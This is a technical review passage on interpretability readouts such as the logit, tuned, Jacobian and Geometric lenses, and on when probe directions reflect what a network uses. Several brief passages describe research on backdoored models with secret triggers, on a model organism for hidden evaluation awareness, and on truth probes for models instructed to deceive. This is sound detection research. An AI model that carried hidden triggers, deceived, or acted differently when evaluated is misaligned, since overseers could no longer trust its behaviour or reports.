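At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output. Even at that layer, a readout can fail to express something the hidden state contains. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this by combining hidden states from one stage of a model's training with the unembedding from another.

A token's score is the product $h \cdot w$ of the last hidden state and the token's row in the unembedding. Between two stages of training, it changes by

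$$\Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

We can't tell from the score alone whether the hidden state or the readout has changed. For example, Pythia-1B was given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". After 1,000 training steps, the model's own unembedding scored "is" above "are". The unembedding from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher.

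He and colleagues therefore measured two things. They call information available if a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and natively expressed if the model's own unembedding scores the right answer above the wrong one. In Pythia-6.9B after 512 training steps, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's own verb choices were still at chance, as were its choices under the best unembedding from any intermediate stage. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers also stayed near chance, so the probe's success came from the hidden states.

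Early in training, the unembedding lagged behind the hidden states in general next-token prediction as well. Applying the unembedding from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B to hidden states from step 256 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 4.5. For states from step 512, the factor was only 1.16. In Pythia, the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training.

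On states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, swapping in the final unembedding raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. Rotating the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 unembedding as closely as possible then lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The rotation preserves the angles between the tokens' rows, so the final unembedding's advantage must have come from where those rows pointed relative to the hidden states.

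To test the cause of the lag, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. With faster learning, the model's own output caught up with the probe sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. They ran each setting only once, on models with 31 million parameters, where the unembedding makes up about 42% of the network, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B.

These experiments vary the stage of training and the logit lens varies the layer, but both apply an unembedding to a hidden state that it did not develop alongside. When the readout fails, the hidden state may lack the information, or the unembedding may not decode it. A probe on the same hidden states helps distinguish these cases, because its success shows that the information was present.

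### Results on more recent models

The advantage of the tuned lens varies widely between applications. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examined a network in which the logit lens was only 5 to 8% accurate in the middle layers, and a fitted linear lens raised this to 30 to 36%. The fitted lens also revealed the first readable signs of a computation six layers earlier, at layer 3. On a phrase that continues "the best of times", units in the first layers already promoted "worst" and "opposite".

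Other comparisons found almost no difference between the two lenses. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct, using lens features such as the rank of the output token at every layer. On three Llama models, accuracy was 77.6 to 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.5 to 77.9% with the tuned lens. The choice of lens may have mattered so little because a classifier fitted on top of a lens can learn to correct for its consistent errors. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found no significant difference between the lenses in a small exploratory test.

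Researchers now often restrict the logit lens to late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of decodability, not of cause. Earlier readings can still be informative with a suitable comparison. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step and looked for the answer before the model had written any reasoning. The correct answer was already the top-ranked word for 89 to 92% of fact-retrieval questions and 39 to 63% of multi-step questions. Plausible wrong answers ranked first in at most 5% of cases.

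### What a smooth convergence curve establishes

When plotted against depth, lens outputs usually approach the final output gradually. The middle of the curve shows how much of the final output each readout can recover at each layer. Its end is uninformative because the logit lens equals the final output at the last layer by definition.

The logit lens curve could rise with depth because later layers refine an early guess, but a much simpler process gives the same curve. Suppose the score that decides between two tokens is the sum of ten independent numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and ten successive layers each add one of them in the unembedding's direction. After $k$ of these layers, the logit lens recovers a share $k/10$ of the score's variance, so the curve rises in a straight line. If each layer gets its number from other positions, and the number doesn't depend on the running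 sum, then no layer has refined a guess. Changing the sum halfway through and checking whether later layers add different numbers would distinguish the two cases.

Belrose and colleagues offer independent evidence for gradual refinement. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time, although the alignment was weak (a cosine of at most 0.05). Layers therefore tend to make small improvements, as would the ten independent additions.

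Averaging can make abrupt changes look smooth. If each text's answer appears suddenly, at a layer that varies evenly between 10 and 30, average accuracy rises steadily over those 20 layers. Individual answers can also appear and then disappear. Kongmanee gave GPT-2 questions with several documents, one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle, the right token first became the top prediction at a similar depth as before, but took more layers to stay there. Some average curves still show abrupt changes. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with the final output rose gradually in Qwen2.5-Omni but jumped at layer 21 in Kimi-Audio.

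The early part of a tuned-lens curve is especially easy to misread, because a fitted readout that recovers nothing from the hidden state will still give the most common tokens, just as a regression with no useful inputs predicts the average. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of these early tokens changed by the last layer. The paper concludes that the model starts with statistical guesses and then refines them, but the high share of common tokens could also mean that the lens recovers little from the first layer.

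To test whether the fitting caused this result, Gupta and colleagues reduced the weight of "the" in the loss a thousandfold. It remained the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers. This makes a simple bias in the loss a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the lens has no separate weights for "the", and learning to predict other common words could also raise the score of "the". A lens fitted without access to the hidden state would show how many of the early predictions come from word frequency alone.

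Lens predictions can also become less accurate as they approach the model's final output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families long sequences of letters, generated by random processes whose correct next-letter probabilities the researchers could calculate. At early to middle layers, tuned lenses fitted to the models' final outputs came closer to the correct probabilities than those outputs did. The researchers suggest that later layers pull the prediction towards patterns from ordinary text. Another possibility is that the lens averages away errors in the final output that it can't predict from the hidden state, and so gives a better prediction than any the network itself uses.

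An intervention can test whether a change in the lens curve corresponds to a change in the model. Gupta and colleagues took the last hidden state from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. At early layers this made little difference, and the model still answered A, B, C or D, but at late layers it made the model answer "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch came at about the layer where the valid options first filled the top ranks of the tuned lens. In Llama3-8B, the switch came earlier than the tuned lens suggested, because words that were not options, such as "neutral", stayed among the top-ranked tokens.

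## The Jacobian lens and disagreements between lenses

The logit lens leaves out the later layers, and the tuned lens fits a linear map to predict their final result. The Jacobian lens measures how the later layers respond when the hidden state changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find words that a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later, even if those words never appear in the current text.

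### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then let the run continue. The final hidden state at position $t$ changes. The final hidden states at later positions may change too, because attention there can draw on position $t$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change at a position $t' \ge t$ is approximately

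$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is a Jacobian. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final hidden state per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one.

This matrix depends on the text. If a question asks how many legs an animal has, strengthening the direction for "spider" may raise the score of "8". In most other texts, it is more likely to raise the score of "spider" itself. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged the Jacobians over texts and over all pairs of positions:

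$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. One such prompt contains 8,256 pairs of positions. The calculation takes many backward passes (the procedure that computes derivatives), but only has to run once per model. It produces one square matrix per layer, which the lens applies before the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

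$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the Jacobian from a position to itself is the identity plus the derivative of the later updates. The logit lens omits that derivative and every effect on later positions. The two lenses converge near the end of the network, where few updates remain.

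Three practical details differ from the formula. Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the published code adds the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states are atypical. If all pairs of positions count equally, adding instead of averaging changes only the overall scale, which the normalisation removes.

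### An average effect compared with a fit

| Lens | Step before the model's normalisation and unembedding | What fixes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Nothing fitted |
| Tuned lens | Matrix $A_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ | Match with the model's final next-token probabilities |
| Jacobian lens | Matrix $J_\ell$ | Average effect of small changes on present and later final hidden states |

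These choices matter in the model with two signs. From layer 5 to layer 19, its last hidden state contains $u$ and $v$ but not their product, which decides the answer. A small change in $u$ changes the product by $v$ times as much, so the effect is positive in some texts and negative in others. When the signs are balanced, these effects average to zero, so the Jacobian lens recovers nothing until layer 20.

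If each sign is +1 in 90% of texts, each averages 0.8, and the Jacobian lens gives a score of $0.8u + 0.8v$. This score is right when both signs are +1, wrong when both are −1, and zero when they differ. With ties broken at random, the lens picks the correct answer 90% of the time. A least-squares readout has the same weights plus a constant of −0.64. The constant breaks every tie correctly, which raises the accuracy to 99%, the same as the tuned lens.

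That the weights agree here is related to a more general result. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the hidden state $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and the final state is a smooth function $f(h)$, then

$$E[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side contains the weights of the best linear readout, the same solution that reservoir computing uses to define capacity. Under these conditions, averaging derivatives gives the same matrix as fitting a regression, so the Jacobian lens would be the linear readout that best recovers the average of the present and later final states.

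Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without Gaussian states, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ substantially, even in one dimension. For $f(h) = h^3$, both are 3 if $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If $h$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. Yan and colleagues allow for such errors. In Qwen3-8B they found smaller errors in layers closer to the output, which they offer as an explanation for the lens's failure in early layers.

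Another difference, which would remain even if the hidden states were Gaussian, is that the Jacobian lens is causal and the tuned lens is correlational. The theorem treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a transformer it also depends on other positions. Suppose the final state copies a number from position 2, and position 1 holds a number that has a correlation of 0.9 with it (both have variance 1). A regression on position 1 gives a slope of 0.9, but the Jacobian is 0 because changing position 1 has no effect on the final state.

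### Unspoken intermediate steps

Many prompts require a model to work out something that it never writes. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of such prompts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the model's next token, and they checked how highly each lens ranked that word.

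The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

On one two-step question, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before 58% of depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of depth onwards, though "Mars" appeared further down its list at some layers.

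The tuned lens's training explains most of this. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, which gives "Mars" almost no probability after this question. Moving half of the lens's probability to "Mars" would halve the probability of every other token and raise the loss by nearly one bit. Training therefore suppresses the intermediate step in the lens's output, even if the hidden state represents it strongly. Training also leads the lens to use any clue about the answer. Once the hidden state shows that the next token will be a colour, the lens can output the most likely colour, even if the network hasn't yet computed the correct one.

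The Jacobian lens has no such loss. Suppose strengthening the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in 20% of texts, and the score of "8" by 1 in 1% of them. The average effects are 0.2 and 0.01, so this direction contributes far more to "spider" than to "8", even when the question is about legs. Including later positions in the average may help, since an unspoken word could come up later, but it does not seem essential, because versions that counted only the present position, or only later ones, gave broadly similar results.

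These results are compatible with the 2023 evidence for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues had shown that it predicted the final output better than the logit lens, with less bias, and that at a late layer of Pythia 410M it depended on directions that also mattered to the model. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that the tuned lens matched Sonnet 4.5's output best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for early exiting. But the 2026 tests looked for words that the model was not about to output, so a lens trained to predict the output was bound to do badly.

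The newer comparison weakens one argument for the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. This supports the suspicion that the common words in early tuned-lens readouts come from the fit rather than from the network's predictions. But Gupta and colleagues studied other models, where the constant may matter less.

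### Readable content by depth

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5. The lenses disagreed most in the first two thirds of the network.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Largely its constant | Mostly noise |
| 38–58% | Few intermediate steps | Likely output | Intermediate steps begin to appear |
| 62–92% | Intermediate steps | Likely output | Intermediate steps |
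| Last layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens often gave the same top word at several neighbouring positions, which suggests that the readout reflects a lasting topic or task more than a reaction to each token. In one run, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" at a range of layers, but in the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

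Several statistics change at about the same depths. In the first third of the layers, no token's score stands out much from the others. The scores then become more uneven, and the top token starts to stay the same from one position to the next. Accuracy at predicting the next token rises slowly through the middle layers and steeply in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers a workspace, after global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once.

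These statistics come from the lens, so the lack of content in early layers could be a fault of the lens. To test for a change in the network itself, the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and measured where the resulting hidden state lay on the line between the hidden states for the two unmixed embeddings. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one end of the line until the mixture crossed a threshold, then switched to the other end.

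This is good evidence that something changes in the network near that depth, although sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Earlier layers may still contain information that a linear readout could recover. In Pythia-160m, a probe recovered almost half the variance in places' coordinates from the embeddings alone. The early layers of Sonnet 4.5 may hold concepts in directions that the averaged Jacobian misses.

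### About 25 directions and at most a tenth of the variance

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in hidden-state space, the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than entries in the hidden state, so these directions can normally be combined to produce any hidden state. Measuring how much of a hidden state the lens describes therefore requires limiting the number of directions used.

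Gurnee and colleagues approximated each hidden state by a sum of a few token directions with positive weights. They counted how many directions they could add before another one improved the approximation no more than it would in a control set of random directions. At the median position, this count was near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and about 25 in the middle layers. Sums of that size explained at most 10 percentage points more of the hidden states' variance than the same number of random directions did.

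The 25 directions do not correspond to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in any single layer's top 25. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared across these layers once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The lens apparently represented the category by listing its members.

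A short list of vocabulary tokens can account for only 10% of the variance, but the rest may still be linearly decodable. A probe can recover the part of speech or the length of a line from directions that don't correspond to any word.

A direction that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the Jacobian lens favours can explain arbitrarily little of the variance, or arbitrarily much. For example, suppose the later layers multiply the first entry of a hidden state by 10 and ignore the second. The Jacobian is then nonzero only for the first entry, even if the second varies a thousand times as much. Similarly, most of a random reservoir's capacity can lie in directions with less than 1% of the energy. Measuring how much the model relies on the readable part requires interventions. When researchers removed its strongest directions,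 Sonnet 4.5 could still perform many tasks.

### Tests on open models

Outside groups have found smaller or less consistent advantages for the Jacobian lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared the weights of backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with those of the original, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely helped when they combined the rankings from all layers, because it also ranked the same unrelated tokens highly at many layers.

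A refined version of the Jacobian lens did better. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. It beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a relevant word among the top ten tokens in 11 of them. However, fitting the weights on tasks with known intermediate steps gives up an advantage of the original lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the original is not fitted to a decoding task, so its failures can reveal something about the network's architecture.

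*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also compares directions from the Jacobian lens and the plain unembedding, using Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Davide and Collovà put false claims into prompts and selected 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although the Jacobian lens still ranked the true answer highly. Removing the false token's direction while the model ran restored the correct answer in 11 of them (44%). They report this recovery for directions from either source, so the choice of lens seems to have made little difference.

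By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude models, intervening along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output substantially more than intervening along those of the other two lenses. Depth could explain part of the discrepancy. Davide and Collovà intervened at layers 19 to 29 of 32, a range of depths in which the logit lens and Jacobian lens also become more alike in Sonnet 4.5. Davide and Collovà's result still counts against the view of Barez and colleagues that the logit lens is largely unsuitable for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as very useful in practice and say that it captures much of the same content, somewhat less reliably.

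### What averaging over contexts loses

The most serious objections concern the average itself. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average of many matrices need not resemble any of them, and show this for four open models. They also derive which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

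Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on final hidden states. The factor $\rho_\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that remains after averaging over texts. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, last over many positions and are similar across texts. This fits the Sonnet 4.5 results, where the lens gave persistent topics and tasks.

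It also means the lens can miss a direction with a strong effect. In the example with balanced signs, $u$ always affects the product, but the effect is positive in half the texts and negative in the other half, so its $\rho_c$ is zero for that output. A word such as "not" could reverse the effect of a concept in the same way. The Jacobian for an individual text would show the effect that cancels in the average.

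To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track three hidden variables that differed in one respect at a time, such as how long they kept their values. The lens's strongest directions matched the variables in almost exactly the predicted order. But when a variable's effect should have cancelled completely across contexts, the transformers represented it in a way that made the effect much more consistent than the theory predicted. Trained networks may therefore lose less to averaging than they would in the worst case.

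The average also gives some pairs of positions much more influence than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one close by, so the average favours the next few tokens. Others involved particular positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

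They then built lenses from only the largest Jacobians and counted the layer-position combinations where an intermediate concept ranked among the top ten tokens. The average count over six tasks was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the largest 20%, and 16.5 with the largest 1%. Small Jacobians thus seem to add noise, but the lens needs more than the few largest pairs.

### Dependence on prompts and vocabulary

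The matrix depends on the prompts used to compute it, but for Sonnet 4.5 the choice of prompts mattered little in the tests so far. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses, 1,000 gave a modest further gain, and changing the kind of text brought no meaningful improvement. But these tests evaluated the lens on the same six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. They don't show how well the lens would work for a concept that is rare in ordinary text, or one that has a different effect in ordinary text than in the case under study.

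The version of the model a lens is fitted to may matter too. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for an AI agent's original premise after the agent has given in to a majority, used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The available Jacobian lens for Gemma had been fitted to the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model, using 100 passages of Wikipedia text.

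All three lenses give single tokens, which makes many concepts hard to recognise. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Barez and colleagues note that a lens might show only "photo" for "photoperiodism", and "photo" could belong to many other words. A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate. We can guess the connection between "spider", "legs" and "eight", but the lens hasn't recovered it. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to phrases, and report that some readouts remain uninterpretable even in the middle layers.

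Turning such lists into a measurement also requires deciding which words count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict when a specially trained model would output a marker. With a word list from Anthropic, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to guessing. With a score based on a longer list, the median rose to 0.717, using the same lens and hidden states. From the first result alone, a reader could easily have wrongly concluded that the lens had failed.

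### The Geometric Lens and its claim to a ground truth

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when two lenses disagree about a hidden state, the model's own computation determines which, if either, is correct. A network with ReLU units divides the space of possible hidden states into regions and computes a single linear function within each. The paper proposes that the true label of a hidden state is the output token to which its region leads.

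Its Geometric Lens finds that token by running the remaining layers without anything that attention would bring in from other positions. It keeps the MLPs and each position's attention to itself. The method needs no training data or averaging over prompts, and unlike the other three lenses, it preserves the nonlinear steps of the later layers.

In one test, a prompt stated that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. The model Phi-2 answered "Lyon". The Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" first at a middle layer, while the logit lens never did. Such examples show that the Geometric Lens can recover answers that other lenses miss, but finding a correct answer at a middle layer doesn't prove that the network computed it there.

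In the two-sign model with balanced signs, the Geometric Lens would give the right answer from layer 5, when both signs reach the last position, because it runs the later MLPs that compute their product. The tuned and Jacobian lenses would first give it at layer 20, and the logit lens at layer 30. The network has not yet computed the product at layer 5, so the Geometric Lens skips ahead even further than the tuned lens.

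The Geometric Lens gives a hidden state a well-defined label, but so does the logit lens, which also depends on nothing outside the model, so uniqueness can't establish that a label is the state's true meaning. The Geometric Lens also follows only one position, so it misses whatever the state contributes to later positions, which the Jacobian lens includes. Each lens measures something different about the same hidden state: what the unembedding would give now, what the final output will probably be, what the state tends to promote across many texts, or what the later layers would produce from this position alone.

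## When readable information is not what the network uses

A readout shows what someone can extract from a hidden state. People often go a step further and conclude that if a quantity is linearly decodable at layer $k$, the network uses it at layer $k$. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The readout's score comes from what the network represents, and not from the fitting of the probe or from easy clues in the text.
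2. The readout's direction (its list of weights, treated as a vector) matches the way the network represents the quantity.
3. Later layers respond when the hidden state changes along that direction.
4. Their response affects the output in question.

Good baselines can show where the decoding score comes from, but they don't test the other three premises, any of which can be false even when decoding is nearly perfect.

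### Large weights on weak directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a regression can recover a quantity almost perfectly and still point in a direction that the network ignores. They describe the hidden state by its principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Let $z_i$ be the coordinate along component $i$, and $f$ the target. As for a reservoir, the best weights under a ridge penalty $\lambda$ are

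$$w = (\Gamma + \lambda I)^{-1} r,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates and $r$ lists their covariances with the target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, $\Gamma$ has their variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so each weight depends on one component alone:

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny covariance. With limited data, even a component unrelated to the target typically has a measured covariance of about $\sigma_z \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of texts, and $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by $\sigma_z^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$, which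 grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero.

Suppose there are 8,000 texts, the target has variance 1, and the hidden state has two components. One is an exact copy of the target. The other is unrelated to it and a thousand times weaker.

| Component | Standard deviation | Measured covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
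| Unrelated | 0.001 | 0.000011 | 11 | 0.001 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated component gets 99% of the squared weight. It barely affects the predictions, because a weight of 11 on a coordinate of about 0.001 adds only about 0.01. But moving the hidden state in the direction of the weights changes almost nothing except the unrelated component. A small penalty removes the problem with almost no loss of prediction accuracy.

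As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, so a component that varies a lot but is uncorrelated with the target still gets a weight near zero.

### Beliefs and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this account on two networks. The first was a small transformer that Adam Shai and colleagues trained in 2024 on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states (three in this case) and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols can predict the next one as well as possible by tracking the probability of each hidden state, called a belief. Shai and colleagues found that linear probes recover these beliefs almost perfectly, but they did not test whether the network uses the directions that the probes read.

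For this process, the correct output for any belief can be calculated exactly. To test a probe, Emneby and colleagues made the smallest change to the final hidden state that would shift the probe's reading to a chosen belief. They then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those implied by that belief.

The second network was Llama-2-7B, which received prompts such as a person's name followed by "was born in 19". Probes had to recover the birth year from the hidden state at the last token of the name. Earlier research had found a direction in this model that controls its answers about birth years, so any failure to change the answer would be due to the probe. In each test, the researchers chose two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and edited the first person's hidden state, replacing its coordinate along the probe's direction with the second person's.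 If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s.

For comparison, they also used distributed alignment search, which searches for the directions along which swapping activations between two runs best produces the correct change in output, without using decoding to choose them.

| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction |
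|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge penalty | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.1 |
| Hidden Markov | Alignment search | 0.003 | 0.002 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

On the hidden Markov network, the unpenalized probe's decoding error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention error was about 100 times larger. Pushing the hidden state along the unpenalized probe's directions had practically no effect on the output. On Llama-2, that probe's intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. This corresponds to a typical miss of 3.7 decades. The ridge probe reduced the miss to 2.7 decades, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

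The researchers fitted the small network's probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so sampling error cannot explain the failure on that network. They did not establish where the misleading covariances came from. One component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, and variation that small may be only rounding error.

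Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem only in Llama-2. There, the decoding error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on new prompts, while the ridge probe's error stayed at about 0.28. On the hidden Markov network, the probe without a penalty still had inert directions, yet it decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe.

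"Inert" here means that changing the hidden state along the direction, within the range of values the network produces, does not affect the output. A tiny change in the hidden state is enough to alter the reading of a probe with very large weights, and two people's hidden states differ very little along a direction of low variance. A much larger change might have affected the output, but the network never reaches such values on its own, so the effect would not show that it uses the direction.

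Emneby and colleagues gave the ridge probes some advantage by choosing the penalty with the lowest intervention error. Still, they chose from about a dozen probes, each fitted only to decode. The chosen probes lay within 26 to 29 degrees of the directions from alignment search, compared with 85 to 90 degrees for the probes without a penalty. An angle of 26 degrees is a close match, because two random directions in Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The theory predicts that regression without a penalty will fail but does not guarantee that ridge regression will succeed, and the evidence that it does comes from these two networks. The derivation also does not cover probes that predict categories, as most probes do in practice.

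### Weights for reading, directions for writing

Even with unlimited data, the best weights for reading a quantity may not be the best direction for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has the entries $(s + n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the quantity to be read and $n$ is unrelated. The best readout subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the state raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $n$ alone. Adding the readout weights instead gives $(s + n + 1,\ n - 1)$, which is the state for $s + 2$ and $n - 1$. This changes $n$ as well as $s$, so it also affects anything that depends on $n$.

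Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from the weights that best separate two classes to the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other. For a two-class label, ridge regression produces the same series as its penalty increases. They scaled the push along each direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, because otherwise a direction could seem better for steering only because it disturbed the model more.

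For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for decoding was never the best for steering at the main layer studied. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference, and a sweep over ten layers gave the same pattern in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This agrees with the birth-year result, where the best penalty was much higher for intervention than for decoding. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

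Another approach restricts the probe to directions that later layers respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) did this and found that steering improved by a median of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median decoding accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the unrestricted probes gained a few points of accuracy from directions that contributed little or nothing to steering.

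### Truth probes and hierarchies

A probe can also combine directions that the network uses with others that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B while the model is under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a fixed list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

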